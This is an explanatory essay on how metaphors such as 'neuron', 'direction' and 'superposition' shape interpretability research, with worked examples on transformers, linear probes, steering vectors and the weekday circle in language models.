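# How metaphors for neural networks shape interpretability research and AI policy

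## What is an explanatory metaphor, and what is inside a language model?

An explanatory metaphor is a comparison that explains how something works by treating it as something more familiar. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers, which a training process has adjusted on example data. Nobody can picture billions of multiplications, so people compare the network to something familiar, such as a brain, a memory, a circuit board or a very good autocomplete. *AI is Like…*, a review by the Institute for Law & AI, lists 55 comparisons used in AI policy. Some of them bear on legal questions with money at stake. In November 2025, a German court and an English court ruled a week apart on whether a trained model holds copies of the works in its training data, and they reached opposite answers.

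Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what happens inside a network between input and output, rely just as heavily on comparisons. They say that concepts are directions, that some layers are memories, and that attention routes information. Some of these comparisons are close to plain descriptions of the equations, while others are guesses about what experiments will find. Distinguishing them takes a little philosophy of science and a basic understanding of how the model works.

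### What a comparison commits anyone to

In her 1966 book *Models and Analogies in Science*, the philosopher Mary Hesse sorted the points of a comparison into three groups. Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, retells her simplest example, in which someone who knows the Earth wonders whether there are people on the Moon. The positive analogy consists of the known similarities, such as the fact that both bodies are spherical. The negative analogy consists of the known differences, such as the fact that the Earth has an atmosphere and the Moon has none. The neutral analogy consists of the points that are still open, such as whether the Moon has people on it, as the Earth does.

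Hesse also set conditions for a good argument from a familiar case to another. The two cases must have observable similarities, the features of the familiar case must be causally related, and the cases must not differ in anything essential. The argument that there are people on the Moon fails the last condition because the Moon has no air.

For a working scientist, the neutral analogy is the useful part because it lists things to check. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models* gives the example of Niels Bohr's model of the atom, in which electrons move on fixed orbits. The model worked well for hydrogen, but when physicists applied it to atoms with more than one electron, the open points turned out to be negative analogies. The model was still useful, because physicists could find its limits only by applying it beyond hydrogen.

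Some metaphors don't fit so neatly into a table of likenesses and differences. Boyd (1993, *Metaphor and theory change*) started from the philosopher Max Black's view that a metaphor carries over a whole system of associations from the familiar thing, and that speaker and listener need not have the same definite likeness in mind. Boyd argued that some scientific metaphors are "theory-constitutive", meaning that they are part of the theory itself and scientists have no literal wording that could replace them. His example was the computer metaphor in psychology, which he said provided "much of the basic theoretical vocabulary of contemporary psychology" (quoted in Finley, 2025, *Embodied Cognition and the Grip of Computational Metaphors*). Psychologists talk about encoding and retrieving memories, mostly without noticing that they are using a computer metaphor.

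*Reference Failure and Scientific Realism* (Cummiskey, 1992) uses Boyd's idea to explain when a metaphorical term fails to refer. Scientists often coin a term before they know what it names, and the metaphor roughly describes what they expect to find. If research finds something that roughly fits the description, the term refers to it. Otherwise the term refers to nothing, as happened with "phlogiston", the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. "Feature", the word interpretability researchers use for a property of the input that a network represents, also looks like a term coined before anyone knew what it names. Researchers define it in different ways, and it may turn out to name several things.

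Metaphors become harder to notice as they become familiar. Finley reviews research suggesting that people process a new metaphor as a comparison but a familiar one as a category, so they come to think of heat as a kind of substance rather than merely like one. In studies by Brookes and Etkina, physics undergraduates who spoke of heat as a substance that moves from place to place also tended to reason about it as an amount that an object contains, even in problems where that reasoning does not apply. Jeppsson and colleagues found that doctoral students relied on such metaphors more than undergraduates did, but did not take this as a sign of naive thinking.

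Computer scientists face a similar problem when they name the parts of their programs. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) criticized AI researchers who called a program's main loop UNDERSTAND, because the name assumed what they had to show. He called such names "wishful mnemonics" and suggested renaming the loop G0034 to see whether anyone could still argue that it implemented some part of understanding. *Truly Part of You* (Read the Sequences) repeats another of his examples, a program that stores the statement HAPPINESS IS-A STATE-OF-MIND. The statement looks like knowledge about happiness, but it no longer does if STATE-OF-MIND is renamed G1073.

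Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, extended the complaint to "neural" networks, machine "learning" and tests. Programs had beaten the human score on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, and headline writers announced that machines were better than people at answering questions. But the dataset tested a very limited version of that skill, and programs could do well on such tests by exploiting statistical shortcuts.

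### Four ways a metaphor can steer work

A comparison can shape a research programme for years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives an example. Some nineteenth-century physicists trying to explain spectral lines, the sharp bands of colour in the light from a glowing gas, thought of atoms as similar to tuning forks. So they looked for groups of lines whose frequencies fitted the pattern of a harmonic oscillator. Quantum theory eventually explained the lines in an entirely different way.

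The tuning fork metaphor led these physicists to study groups of related lines rather than single lines. A metaphor probably has the most influence when it determines the unit of study, because researchers then count everything else in that unit. Someone who thinks of a network as a brain will start with its neurons, while someone who thinks of it as a circuit will start with the connections between components.

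A metaphor can also affect which tools researchers choose. The Institute for Law & AI's review points out that the words used for a technology affect which disciplines work on it and what tools they bring. In interpretability, the link is often direct. For example, if researchers think of concepts as directions, the obvious tool is one that finds directions.

An analogy can also affect what researchers count as evidence. A physicist with tuning forks in mind would count a set of lines in the right pattern as a discovery, but would take a set without it to mean that the search had not succeeded yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia, quoting the historian Nancy Stepan, warns that a misleading analogy can become self-perpetuating when it leads researchers to "construct… data that conform to it".

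Finally, a metaphor can determine what counts as a solution. In the Soviet Union of the early 1950s, official campaigns attacked cybernetics, and Marxist-Leninist philosophers rejected the comparison between man and machine. According to *AI is Like…*, Soviet science came to treat computers solely as "tools to think with", and research attention moved to managing large complex systems. The United States later spent $1 billion on a ten-year programme for "machines that think". A success in one country would not have counted as a success in the other. The metaphor's influence is hard to separate from that of politics in this case. A milder form of the same difficulty arises with neural networks, because researchers may have a method first and find the comparison afterwards. Showing that a metaphor steered them requires evidence that it came before the method and that they had other options.

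### From text to the next token

Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) sets out its equations, which describe the whole computation in a handful of steps.

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens and a table with one row for each. It looks up each token's row, which is a vector, or list of numbers. In large models, each vector has thousands of numbers.

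From then on, the model keeps one such list for every token in the text. This list, called the residual stream, works like a running total, although its name suggests something flowing. Each layer computes a new vector from the current total, and the model adds that vector to the total. A transformer layer has two parts that do this, first an attention block and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, sometimes called a feed-forward network.

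The attention block is the only place where tokens affect one another. It consists of several attention heads working side by side. For the token at position *i*, a head gives a weight to every position *j* up to and including *i*. To get the weights it multiplies the vector at *i* by one matrix to make a "query" and the vector at each *j* by another to make a "key", then takes the dot product of the two: multiply the lists entry by entry and add up the results. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The head's output is then a weighted sum:

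output at *i* = Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ · (*x*ⱼ *W*)

Here *x*ⱼ is the vector at position *j*, *a*ᵢⱼ is its weight, and *W* is a matrix specific to that head. If a head gives weight 0.9 to one earlier token and 0.1 to another, its output is 0.9 times the one token's transformed vector plus 0.1 times the other's.

The MLP layer handles each position separately. It contains a large number of neurons, and each neuron has a list of input weights and a list of output weights. Its activation is

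*n* = *g*(*x* · *w*_in)

where *x* is the current residual stream at that position and *g* is a simple function that bends the result, for example by turning negative numbers into zero. The layer multiplies each neuron's output weights by its activation, sums over all the neurons, and adds the result to the stream.

For example, suppose the stream holds just two numbers, (3, 1), and a neuron has input weights (1, −1). The dot product is 3 − 1 = 2, which is positive, so the activation is 2. If the neuron's output weights are (0, 5), it adds 2 × (0, 5) = (0, 10), and the stream becomes (3, 11). If the stream had started as (1, 3), the dot product would have been −2, the activation would have been zero, and the neuron would have added nothing.

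After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

Every component adds its output to the same total, so the final scores are also sums. Ferrando and colleagues use this to split a predicted token's score into direct contributions from each head and each MLP layer. The split involves a small simplification, because models rescale the stream before each block and the method treats the rescaling factor as a constant. It also covers only direct contributions. A head can add little to the final score directly but still matter a great deal by changing what a later layer computes.

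The distinction between weights and activations matters for nearly every metaphor in this field. The weights are the entries of all those matrices. Training sets them, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. The activations are the numbers the model computes while processing a particular input, and they change with every token. People who ask what a model "contains" may mean either. A court asking about copies in a distributed model is asking about weights, while a researcher watching the model process a sentence is usually looking at activations.

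### Reading a property out of a model

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents the difference between true and false statements. They can run a few thousand statements through it, save the residual stream at some layer for each one, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to sort the saved vectors into true and false. A linear probe, one of the simplest and most widely used kinds, consists of a list of numbers *w* and a threshold *b*, and outputs "true" for a saved vector *x* when *w* · *x* exceeds *b*. If the probe does well on statements it wasn't trained on, the property is decodable, meaning that anyone with the right *w* can recover it from the activations.

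A probe can detect information in a model that the model doesn't use. Similarly, a mechanic can estimate a car's age from the rust on its door, but the engine doesn't use the rust. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes several ways for a probe to mislead. It may detect something that correlates with the property instead of the property itself. For example, word frequency correlates with part of speech, so a probe for part of speech might be detecting how common a word is. A flexible enough probe can also score well by exploiting noise. Even when the property itself is present, the later layers may never use it.

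A probe can do well by memorising individual words. To check for this, researchers use control tasks, in which they give each word a random label and train the probe on those labels. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains that comparing the probe's performance on the real and random labels measures how selective it is for the concept. If the probe learns random labels just as easily, its success reveals little about the model. But control tasks don't show whether the model uses the concept. To test that, researchers need an intervention, in which they change or remove something inside the model and see what happens to the output.

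Elazar and colleagues did this by erasing the very direction that a linear probe had found. If *v* is that direction, scaled to length one, the simplest form of the operation is

*x*′ = *x* − (*x* · *v*) *v*

This subtracts the part of the activation along *v* and leaves the rest unchanged. If the model then does worse at its task, it was relying on something along *v*. Another common intervention is patching, where a researcher copies an activation from one run of the model into a run on a different input.

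The information a probe can decode from a model can differ greatly from what the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a True/False probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model. It broke the probe's direction into parts using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few items from a long learned list. It then ranked these items in two ways, by how closely they lined up with the probe and by how sensitive the model's behaviour was to them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing the items on which the rankings agreed flipped the model's output up to 27% of the time, against 6% for an equal number of items that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones. Removing the probe-only items mainly disturbed the probe's own reading. The model still wrote coherent text throughout, which matters because a badly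 damaged model would change its answers anyway. These results come from one probe on one model, so the 12% figure may not hold for others.

A component can also affect a model's output when a probe recovers little information from it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count the objects in an image. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count from the tokens that covered the objects, yet patching those tokens changed the model's prediction. In the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the same tokens, but patching them no longer changed the answer.

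Interventions also have limits. Patching shows that a token influences the answer, but not whether it carries the count or some intermediate signal. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports different results in two models that handle both images and text. In Chameleon-7B, intervening along a single direction had the effect expected from the probe. In BAGEL's understanding path, the probe was just as informative, but removing the direction, or even a larger set of directions, had no selective effect. The information seemed too entangled with the model's general capacity to be removed separately.

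The same paper observes that sweeping a model with probes takes little compute, while sweeping it with interventions takes a lot. This gives researchers a reason to use probes that is unrelated to any metaphor, and anyone who attributes the popularity of probes to the idea that concepts are directions must account for it.

### Three questions, tried on the word "neuron"

Hesse's three analogies can be used to divide any metaphor for a neural network into three parts. The **literal part** is what the equations already contain. The **added claim** is what the metaphor predicts beyond the equations, which only experiments can settle. The **hidden part** is what the metaphor leaves out, including the known differences between the network and the familiar thing, and anything in the network that has no counterpart in the familiar thing.

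"Neuron" has a solid literal part. There really is a unit that takes many inputs, weights them, adds them up and produces one number, which then scales what the unit passes on. The equations even give a reason to single these units out. Ferrando and colleagues show this by starting from a network that only multiplies, with output *x W*₁ *W*₂. Rotate the numbers in the middle with a matrix *O* and undo the rotation straight afterwards, and the output stays exactly the same:

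*x W*₁ *O O*⁻¹ *W*₂ = *x W*₁ *W*₂

A rotation that the second multiplication undoes can change every number in the middle without changing what the network does, so the original numbers were not special. An MLP layer does not allow this because it applies *g* to each number separately between the two multiplications, and rotating before applying *g* generally changes the result. The design of the layer therefore picks out a particular set of axes, which are the neurons.

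The added claim is that each neuron responds to one recognisable thing and can be understood by itself. Ferrando and colleagues say that the design makes neurons more likely to be independently meaningful, and the algebra supports nothing stronger. Renaming the neuron "unit 4071", as in McDermott's test, makes it clear that the claim needs evidence about which inputs give the unit a large activation, whether those inputs have anything in common, and how setting it to zero changes the output.

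The word "neuron" hides differences between brain cells and their counterparts in a transformer. A brain cell sends pulses over time and its connections keep changing, while a transformer's neuron outputs one number per token and its weights are fixed after training. Mitchell describes the inspiration from the brain as loose, "with vast differences". The word also hides parts of the transformer. Ferrando and colleagues use "neuron" only for the values that come out of *g*, and "unit" or "dimension" for the rest, so attention heads and the residual stream contain no neurons in this sense. The model also runs each neuron with the same weights at every position in the text, so a thousand-token document gives a thousand activations for one neuron.

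## Are concepts stored as directions?

The residual stream contains no neurons, so most researchers who study what it holds look for directions instead. An activation with 4,000 numbers is a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, and a direction is a fixed way of moving that point, such as adding 2 to the first number and subtracting 1 from the second. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that features of the input, such as the language of a text or the truth of a statement, correspond to such directions.

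The idea that concepts are stored as directions follows partly from the equations. A neuron takes a dot product with the residual stream, so it responds to movement along one direction and is unaffected by movement at right angles to it. Only experiments can establish the further claim that concepts people can name line up with directions.

The idea that concepts are stored as directions is older than the transformer. In 2013, researchers working with word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers, noticed that the step from "man" to "woman" was about the same as the step from "king" to "queen". This suggested a test with questions of the form "*a* is to *b* as *c* is to what?" A program computes *b* − *a* + *c* and picks the word whose vector is closest in direction to the result. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that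 a well-known set of word vectors called GloVe scored 75% on tests like this, but the same vectors scored less than 30% on a larger test called BATS. Regular steps existed for some relations, but the arithmetic did not work in general.

### Reading a direction and adding one

The hypothesis combines two claims, which Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate. One is that an activation *x* is a sum of feature directions:

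*x* = *z*₁*a*₁ + *z*₂*a*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*a*ₘ

Here *z*ᵢ is how strongly feature *i* is present in the text and *a*ᵢ is its direction. The other claim is that a linear probe *b*ᵢ recovers the strength of each feature:

*z*ᵢ ≈ *b*ᵢ · *x*

To change a feature instead of reading it, researchers add a multiple of some vector *v* to the activation, which they call steering:

*x*′ = *x* + α*v*

The best direction for probing a concept can differ from the best direction for steering it, even with two features and two numbers. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has the direction (1, 1). A text with a cat strength of 1 and a happy strength of 2 gives the activation (1, 0) + 2 × (1, 1) = (3, 2). The dot product with cat's own direction is 3 instead of 1, because "happy" contributes 2. The right probe for "cat" is (1, −1), which gives 3 − 2 = 1. For steering, adding (1, 0) raises only the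 cat strength, while adding (1, −1) gives (4, 1), which raises the cat strength to 3 but also lowers the happy strength from 2 to 1.

A probe that reads a concept perfectly may still be the wrong vector to add to a model's activations. Garg and colleagues show that a model can store features as a sum of directions and still need something more complicated than a dot product to read them out, particularly when it has more features than dimensions.

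*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) makes a more general version of this point by examining how each vector changes when the coordinates change. If someone measures cloth in centimetres instead of metres, the number for its length becomes a hundred times larger and the price per unit of length becomes a hundred times smaller. A steering vector changes like the length, and a probe changes like the price. Both are lists of the same number of values, so they look interchangeable in code, but treating them as the same object requires choosing how to measure angles and distances.

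In some parts of a transformer, the choice of coordinates is arbitrary. Multiplying an attention head's query matrix by any invertible matrix, and its key matrix by the matching inverse, leaves every attention score the same but can completely change the angles between query vectors. Those angles therefore depend on which of many equivalent pairs of matrices the model uses. The same change has no effect on the residual stream, so it gives no reason to distrust angles there.

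### Strong, weak and causal versions

"Features are directions" could mean that all features are directions or that some are. Lee and colleagues credit the distinction to Smith, who in 2024 called these the strong and weak forms. A single feature that is not a direction would refute the strong form. The weak form is much harder to refute, and most researchers rely on it, whether or not they say so.

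Park and colleagues proposed a third version, which starts from pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen". It comes in three forms:

- **Subspace:** the differences between the two words in every pair lie in one shared subspace, for instance along a single line.
- **Measurement:** a linear probe can measure the concept.
- **Intervention:** adding a steering vector changes the concept.

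The intervention form also requires the steering vector to leave alone any concept that can vary independently. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) writes this condition as

Pr(*z* | ℓ + α*v*) = Pr(*z* | ℓ)

where ℓ is the vector for the text, *v* is the steering vector and *z* is the other concept. A vector that turns "king" into "queen" should not also turn English into French.

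Park and colleagues tied these forms together with a way of measuring angles that they call a causal inner product. A transformer's last step is a dot product between the text's final vector and a vector for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the token vectors by an invertible matrix and the text vectors by its inverse transpose leaves the probabilities unchanged, and they used this freedom to define the inner product. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) summarises the result as fitting probing and steering into one geometry.

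This result holds only for the last layer, because only that layer's output is multiplied with the token vectors in a dot product. Lee and colleagues point out that experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and nobody has explained why. Park and colleagues also reported that concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, had directions at right angles in Llama 2 7B, a Meta language model. This evidence was weaker than it seemed, because even random concepts come out nearly at right angles when there are thousands of dimensions, as Golechha and Nandi later observed.

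### The Othello model

The best-known test of the hypothesis used the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs and flip any row of the opponent's discs they enclose. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a small transformer trained to predict legal next moves from lists of moves alone, without the rules or any description of the board. A non-linear probe could still recover the position of the discs from the model's activations, while linear probes did poorly. This looked like a counterexample to the strong form of the hypothesis.

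In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same model using different labels. They classified each square as "mine", "yours" or empty, from the point of view of the player whose turn it was, instead of black, white or empty as in the earlier probes. Linear probes for black and white had scored between 62% and 75%, depending on the layer, while guessing the most common state of each square at each move scored 62%. Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" rose from 91% to 99% by the middle of the model. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same figures, from 90.8% to 99.5%.

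Converting between the two descriptions of the board requires knowing only whose turn it is, because "mine" means black on odd-numbered moves and white on even-numbered ones. A linear probe that reads black correctly from the "mine" direction on one move will therefore read it backwards on the next, because a single dot product can't switch its sign. A non-linear probe can, which is why the earlier probes succeeded.

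To find out whether the model used these directions, Nanda and colleagues ran 1,000 tests in which they pushed the activations along one direction to change the owner of a disc. They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The push reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about the same as the 0.12 that a more elaborate non-linear edit had achieved. However, the directions do not explain everything the model does, because in the second half of the game it often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than it computed the full board.

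Nanda and colleagues found strong evidence that this model uses linear features, but their result makes the hypothesis harder to test. When a linear probe fails, the feature may be non-linear, or the researcher may have probed for the wrong one.

### Steering language models

Large language models have no agreed list of features to check, so much of the evidence comes from steering. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes the most famous case. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, descriptions of it in several languages, and pictures of it. When they fixed the direction's strength at ten times its normal maximum, the model brought every conversation round to the bridge and, when asked about its physical form, said it was the bridge.

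This shows that the direction can control the output. But ten times the maximum is far outside the model's ordinary range, and one success doesn't show how often steering works. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) studied 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. For each set, he averaged the activations for answers that showed the behaviour, subtracted the average for answers that did not, and added the difference to the residual stream of Llama 2 7B Chat. Tan and colleagues had earlier found that such vectors usually help on average, but have no effect on some questions, push answers the wrong way on others, and fail altogether for some behaviours.

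Braun found that steering was more reliable on behaviours for which the individual differences between the two kinds of answer pointed in similar directions, and for which the two groups of activations were well separated along the steering vector. He concluded that steering fails when a straight line is a poor approximation to how the model represents the behaviour. The results fit this explanation, but they would also fit another, in which a set of questions about, say, ambition covers several behaviours, each with its own direction. He also built steering vectors from seven types of prompt and found that they pointed in noticeably different directions but worked about equally well, which makes it harder to claim that a behaviour has a single direction.

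### The days of the week

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known challenge to the strong form of the claim that concepts are stored as directions. In the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the activations for the days of the week lie around a circle in calendar order, as do those for the months.

To see why a circle causes trouble, number the days from Monday as 0 and place day *k* at the angle 2π*k*/7. Its two coordinates are then cos(2π*k*/7) and sin(2π*k*/7):

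| Day | *k* | First axis | Second axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | 2 | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | 3 | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | 4 | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | 5 | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 6 | 0.62 | −0.78 |

Tuesday and Sunday share the coordinate 0.62 on the first axis, so a probe that reads only that axis cannot distinguish them. Tilting the axis by ten degrees gives every day its own value but puts the days in the order Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday. Moving two days ahead on a single axis takes a different step for each starting day, whereas with both axes it is always the same rotation.

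To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day.

Individual days are still easy to identify from their positions on a circle. On the first axis, Monday scores 1 and no other day scores more than 0.62, so a probe with a threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday perfectly. One direction is enough to represent whether it is Monday, but representing which day it is takes two. Engels and colleagues accept that the circle is linear in the sense that it lies in a flat plane, but they object to the claim that every feature is one-dimensional.

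The days of the week may form seven separate clusters in a model's activations rather than a continuous circle. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved activations steadily around the circle in an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The output hardly changed near each day, then changed quickly on the way to the next. They also collected the activations for tens of thousands of weekday names in ordinary web text. After they subtracted the effect of the surrounding words, the activations formed seven clusters with little between them. Seven clusters are easier to reconcile with one direction per day than a continuous circle is. However, some of the abrupt change comes from the model's vocabulary having seven separate weekday names, and a feature that varies smoothly, such as colour, might behave differently.

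### Codes that depend on size

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a code that no set of separate subspaces can capture, unlike a circle, which fits in a plane. They trained recurrent networks, an older design that reads one token at a time and keeps a single running state, to repeat sequences of up to nine random symbols. Rather than giving each position in the sequence its own direction, the smallest networks stored every position along the same directions but at different sizes, like the layers of an onion.

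The digits of a number work in a similar way. In 472, the 7 counts tens and the 2 counts ones, but all three digits are combined in a single quantity. Extracting the 7 requires subtracting the 400 first, because simple multiplication can't isolate it.

Csordás and colleagues tested three explanations by using each one to swap symbols in the stored state. The table shows the share of attempts that produced the intended sequence.

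| Size of the state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each symbol | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| A subspace for each pair of neighbours | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion code | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The linear explanations fail completely for the two smallest networks, so the strong form is false as a claim about all neural networks. Whether it holds for transformers is less clear. The larger networks learned a linear solution, which suggests that networks use directions when their states are large enough. A language model's residual stream is larger than any of these networks' states, but it also has to store far more than nine symbols.

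### Facts that become linear with repetition

Some features may be linear only if the model has met them often enough. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied 25 kinds of fact, such as the capital of a country or the chief executive of a company. For each kind, they asked whether one linear formula could stand in for everything the model does between the subject and the answer:

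*o* ≈ *Ws* + *b*

Here *s* is the activation for the subject (France) in a middle layer, *o* is the final activation that produces the answer (Paris), and the matrix *W* and vector *b* are the same for every country. This is a looser sense of "linear" than storing a concept as a single direction, because *W* can stretch and rotate *s*.

They estimated *W* and *b* from eight examples and used them to edit the subject's activation so that the model would give a different answer. The edits worked more often when the subject and answer had appeared together more often in the training data, with a correlation of 0.82. In OLMo-7B, a model with public training data, the edits worked more than 90% of the time on average once the pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. How early in training a relation reached the threshold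 made no difference.

Merullo and colleagues studied three models and did not experiment with changing the training data, so they could not show that repetition causes the linear structure. Models also recall frequent facts better, and it is hard to separate this effect from the linear structure. But better recall can't fully explain that structure, because Hernandez and colleagues had earlier found relations, such as the one between a company and its chief executive, that a model had learned well but no linear formula captured.

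### What would count as a counterexample?

In March 2026, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues replied to the argument from circles in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They trained a small network to compress lists of which words appeared in passages of Wikipedia. The twelve months formed a circle even though the code was linear by design, with each of 10,000 words having its own direction.

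The circle of months came from the text, where January appears with December and February more often than with August. A network with few dimensions saves space by giving similar directions to words that occur together, so "December" helps it reconstruct "Christmas". A linear decoder could recover the months, explaining 98% of their variation. When Prieto and colleagues gave the network more dimensions, the months' directions moved closer to right angles with each other and the circle disappeared.

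They distinguish these circles from circles that a network builds in order to calculate. They trained another network to predict the direction of one American city from another, such as north-west or south-east, and linear probes could recover each city's coordinates from the network's activations. Plotting the coordinates produced a map of the United States. Keeping only this part of the activations left the network 93% accurate, while removing it cut accuracy to 22%. The map consists of two ordinary directions, although it looks like a complicated shape. Similarly, a defender of the hypothesis can describe the weekday circle as two linear features, a cosine and a sine.

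That defence is legitimate, but it shows how easily the hypothesis can escape a counterexample. Lee and colleagues argue that the weak form cannot be refuted at all as it stands, because a defender can always say that a troublesome feature was not one of the "some". They propose that anyone making a claim about linear representation should name the model, the layer, the feature and the dataset. The claim is then that some *W* and *b* exist for which

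average error of (*Wx* + *b*) ≤ ε

where *x* is the activation at that layer, the average is over the named dataset, and ε is the error the researcher will tolerate. They treat this as a claim about how a representation forms. Whether the model uses the representation is a separate claim, which only an intervention can test.

The Othello results can be stated as two testable claims of this kind. In the middle of that model, the hypothesis holds for squares labelled "mine", "yours" or empty, with a linear probe error of 1% on unseen games. When the squares are labelled black, white or empty instead, the best linear probe there has an error of about 25%.

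The drawback of this precision is that many local results do not establish a general law. Researchers usually appeal to the hypothesis when they want to use a linear tool on a feature that nobody has tested, but Lee and colleagues' definition does not justify doing so. It also doesn't explain why some features are linear and others aren't, which they list as an open problem.

### Unused directions and wrong labels

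A model can represent concepts in an orderly arrangement and still compute its answers without using that arrangement. The word "stored" obscures this because it suggests that the model will later retrieve what it has stored. GPT-2 represents the weekdays in a circle, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions that Engels and colleagues asked.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B, which is good at questions like "What is six months after August?", answers them using ordinary addition. It adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February, rather than turning a circle of months through six places. It does the addition around layer 18, at the last token of the question, and the researchers could not reliably find a circle for the answer there until layers 22 to 25. When they copied the relevant part of the activations from "6+8="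 into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying from a question about months into a sum produced the expected number in more than 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too large as correct.

This is compatible with the experiments of Engels and colleagues, who changed the circle at the word for the starting day or month. The circle can encode the starting month without being used to do the addition. The layer that does the addition also uses circles, but they repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, which suits decimal numbers, rather than every 12.

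A direction that the model uses may still be mislabeled. A direction that activates for the Golden Gate Bridge might stand for bridges in general, or for famous landmarks. Beckmann and Queloz explain that researchers therefore have to check specificity as well as sensitivity, by looking for other inputs that activate the direction just as strongly. Templeton and colleagues did this and found that only the Golden Gate Bridge produced the strongest activations, although similar bridges produced weak ones.

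The weekday circle shows how a plausible label can be wrong. Engels and colleagues noticed that "very early on Monday" moved the activation for Monday slightly towards Sunday, while "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday, and they took this as a sign that the circle tracked time continuously. Gupta and colleagues found the same shifts, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far as clock times did. When they gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and pushed the activation halfway to the next day, the predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. The model did represent the time of day, but almost entirely along a direction outside the plane of the circle. A push of the same size along that direction made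 the predicted hour 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

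## Do networks pack more concepts than they have neurons?

A space with 4,000 dimensions has room for only 4,000 directions at right angles to one another, but a language model can write about far more than 4,000 people, places and ideas. If each of these has its own direction in the residual stream, many of the directions must overlap. Superposition is the proposal that networks store more features than they have dimensions or neurons, along directions that overlap slightly, and that this causes some errors when later layers read the features back.

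The idea began with image models. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Some of its neurons respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve. Others, which researchers call polysemantic, respond to several things with no obvious connection. One, for example, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues also traced a car detector whose signal seemed to spread, in the next layer, across neurons that mainly detected dogs. They concluded that the network had stored information about the car in these dog neurons, and that a later layer could recover it.

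Researchers observe polysemantic neurons, and superposition is one possible explanation for them, as Chan stressed in *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* (2024). A network can have polysemantic neurons without storing more concepts than it has neurons. Suppose two neurons store "dog" along the direction (1, 1) and "car" along (1, −1). The first neuron's activation rises for both dogs and cars, but the two directions are at right angles, and the two neurons hold only two concepts.

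### Three concepts in a plane

To study packing where they could see it, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to squeeze a list of feature strengths into fewer numbers and then rebuild the list:

*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Here *x* is the list of strengths, *h* is the shorter list, and each column of *W* is the direction for one feature. The second line takes the dot product of *h* with each feature's direction and adds an adjustment *b*. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero.

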